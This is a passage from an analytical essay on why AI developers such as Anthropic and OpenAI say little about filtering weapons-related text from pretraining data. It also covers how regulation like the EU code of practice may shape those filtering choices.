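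Mowshowitz and The Next Web discuss the biological part of the August report at some length but do not mention a filter for weapons text. Both were mainly interested in what was new, so they may have left out a measure that Anthropic had already disclosed.

### What secrecy hides

The public record probably makes guards look more common, relative to pretraining filters, than they are. Users notice when a model refuses to answer, and a bug bounty works only if outsiders know what they are trying to get past. Users have almost no way to notice a filter, since a model that lacks a fact because of filtering looks much like one that never learned it for some other reason.

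In 2025, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI attributed companies' silence about pretraining to trade secrets and copyright risks. Both concerns apply to ordinary training data and have little to do with weapons. A company might be glad to say that it had removed dangerous text but reluctant to answer the questions that would follow about where the rest of its data came from.

Anthropic's February note supports Biderman's view that outsiders could not know whether companies filtered their data. The company had removed data to reduce dangerous capabilities, but nothing in its usual description of its training data indicated this. Any other developer that describes its filtering only in general terms, without mentioning weapons text, may have no weapons filter, a narrow one or a very strict one.

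Anthropic's response to more serious findings should also not be taken as typical. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Other companies may have relied on filtering more than Anthropic did, or less.

### Regulation as another cause

By 2026, regulation also influenced how developers assessed their models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework as well as those in its own scaling policy. Anthropic wrote in its February report that it used separate compliance documents for laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

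The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to recommending a data filter. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a suitable safeguard, along with monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to behave more safely, and releasing it in stages. The code requires companies that sign it to use appropriate safeguards but does not specifically require filtering.

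The code came too late to have caused the filters that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4o and gpt-oss. OpenAI had announced the GPT-4o filter almost a year earlier, and it must have finished pretraining gpt-oss by the time the code appeared. The code could have influenced the data for later models, possibly including Opus 4.6, although Anthropic cited dangerous capabilities, not regulation, as its reason for removing data.

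Regulation and capability findings can also both contribute to a company's decision to filter its data. Under the code, developers are expected to assess serious risks and choose safeguards that reduce them to an acceptable level, so a worrying test result could lead a company to filter in order to comply. To separate the two influences, outsiders would need to know whether the company would have filtered without the legal pressure, which would probably require access to its internal records.
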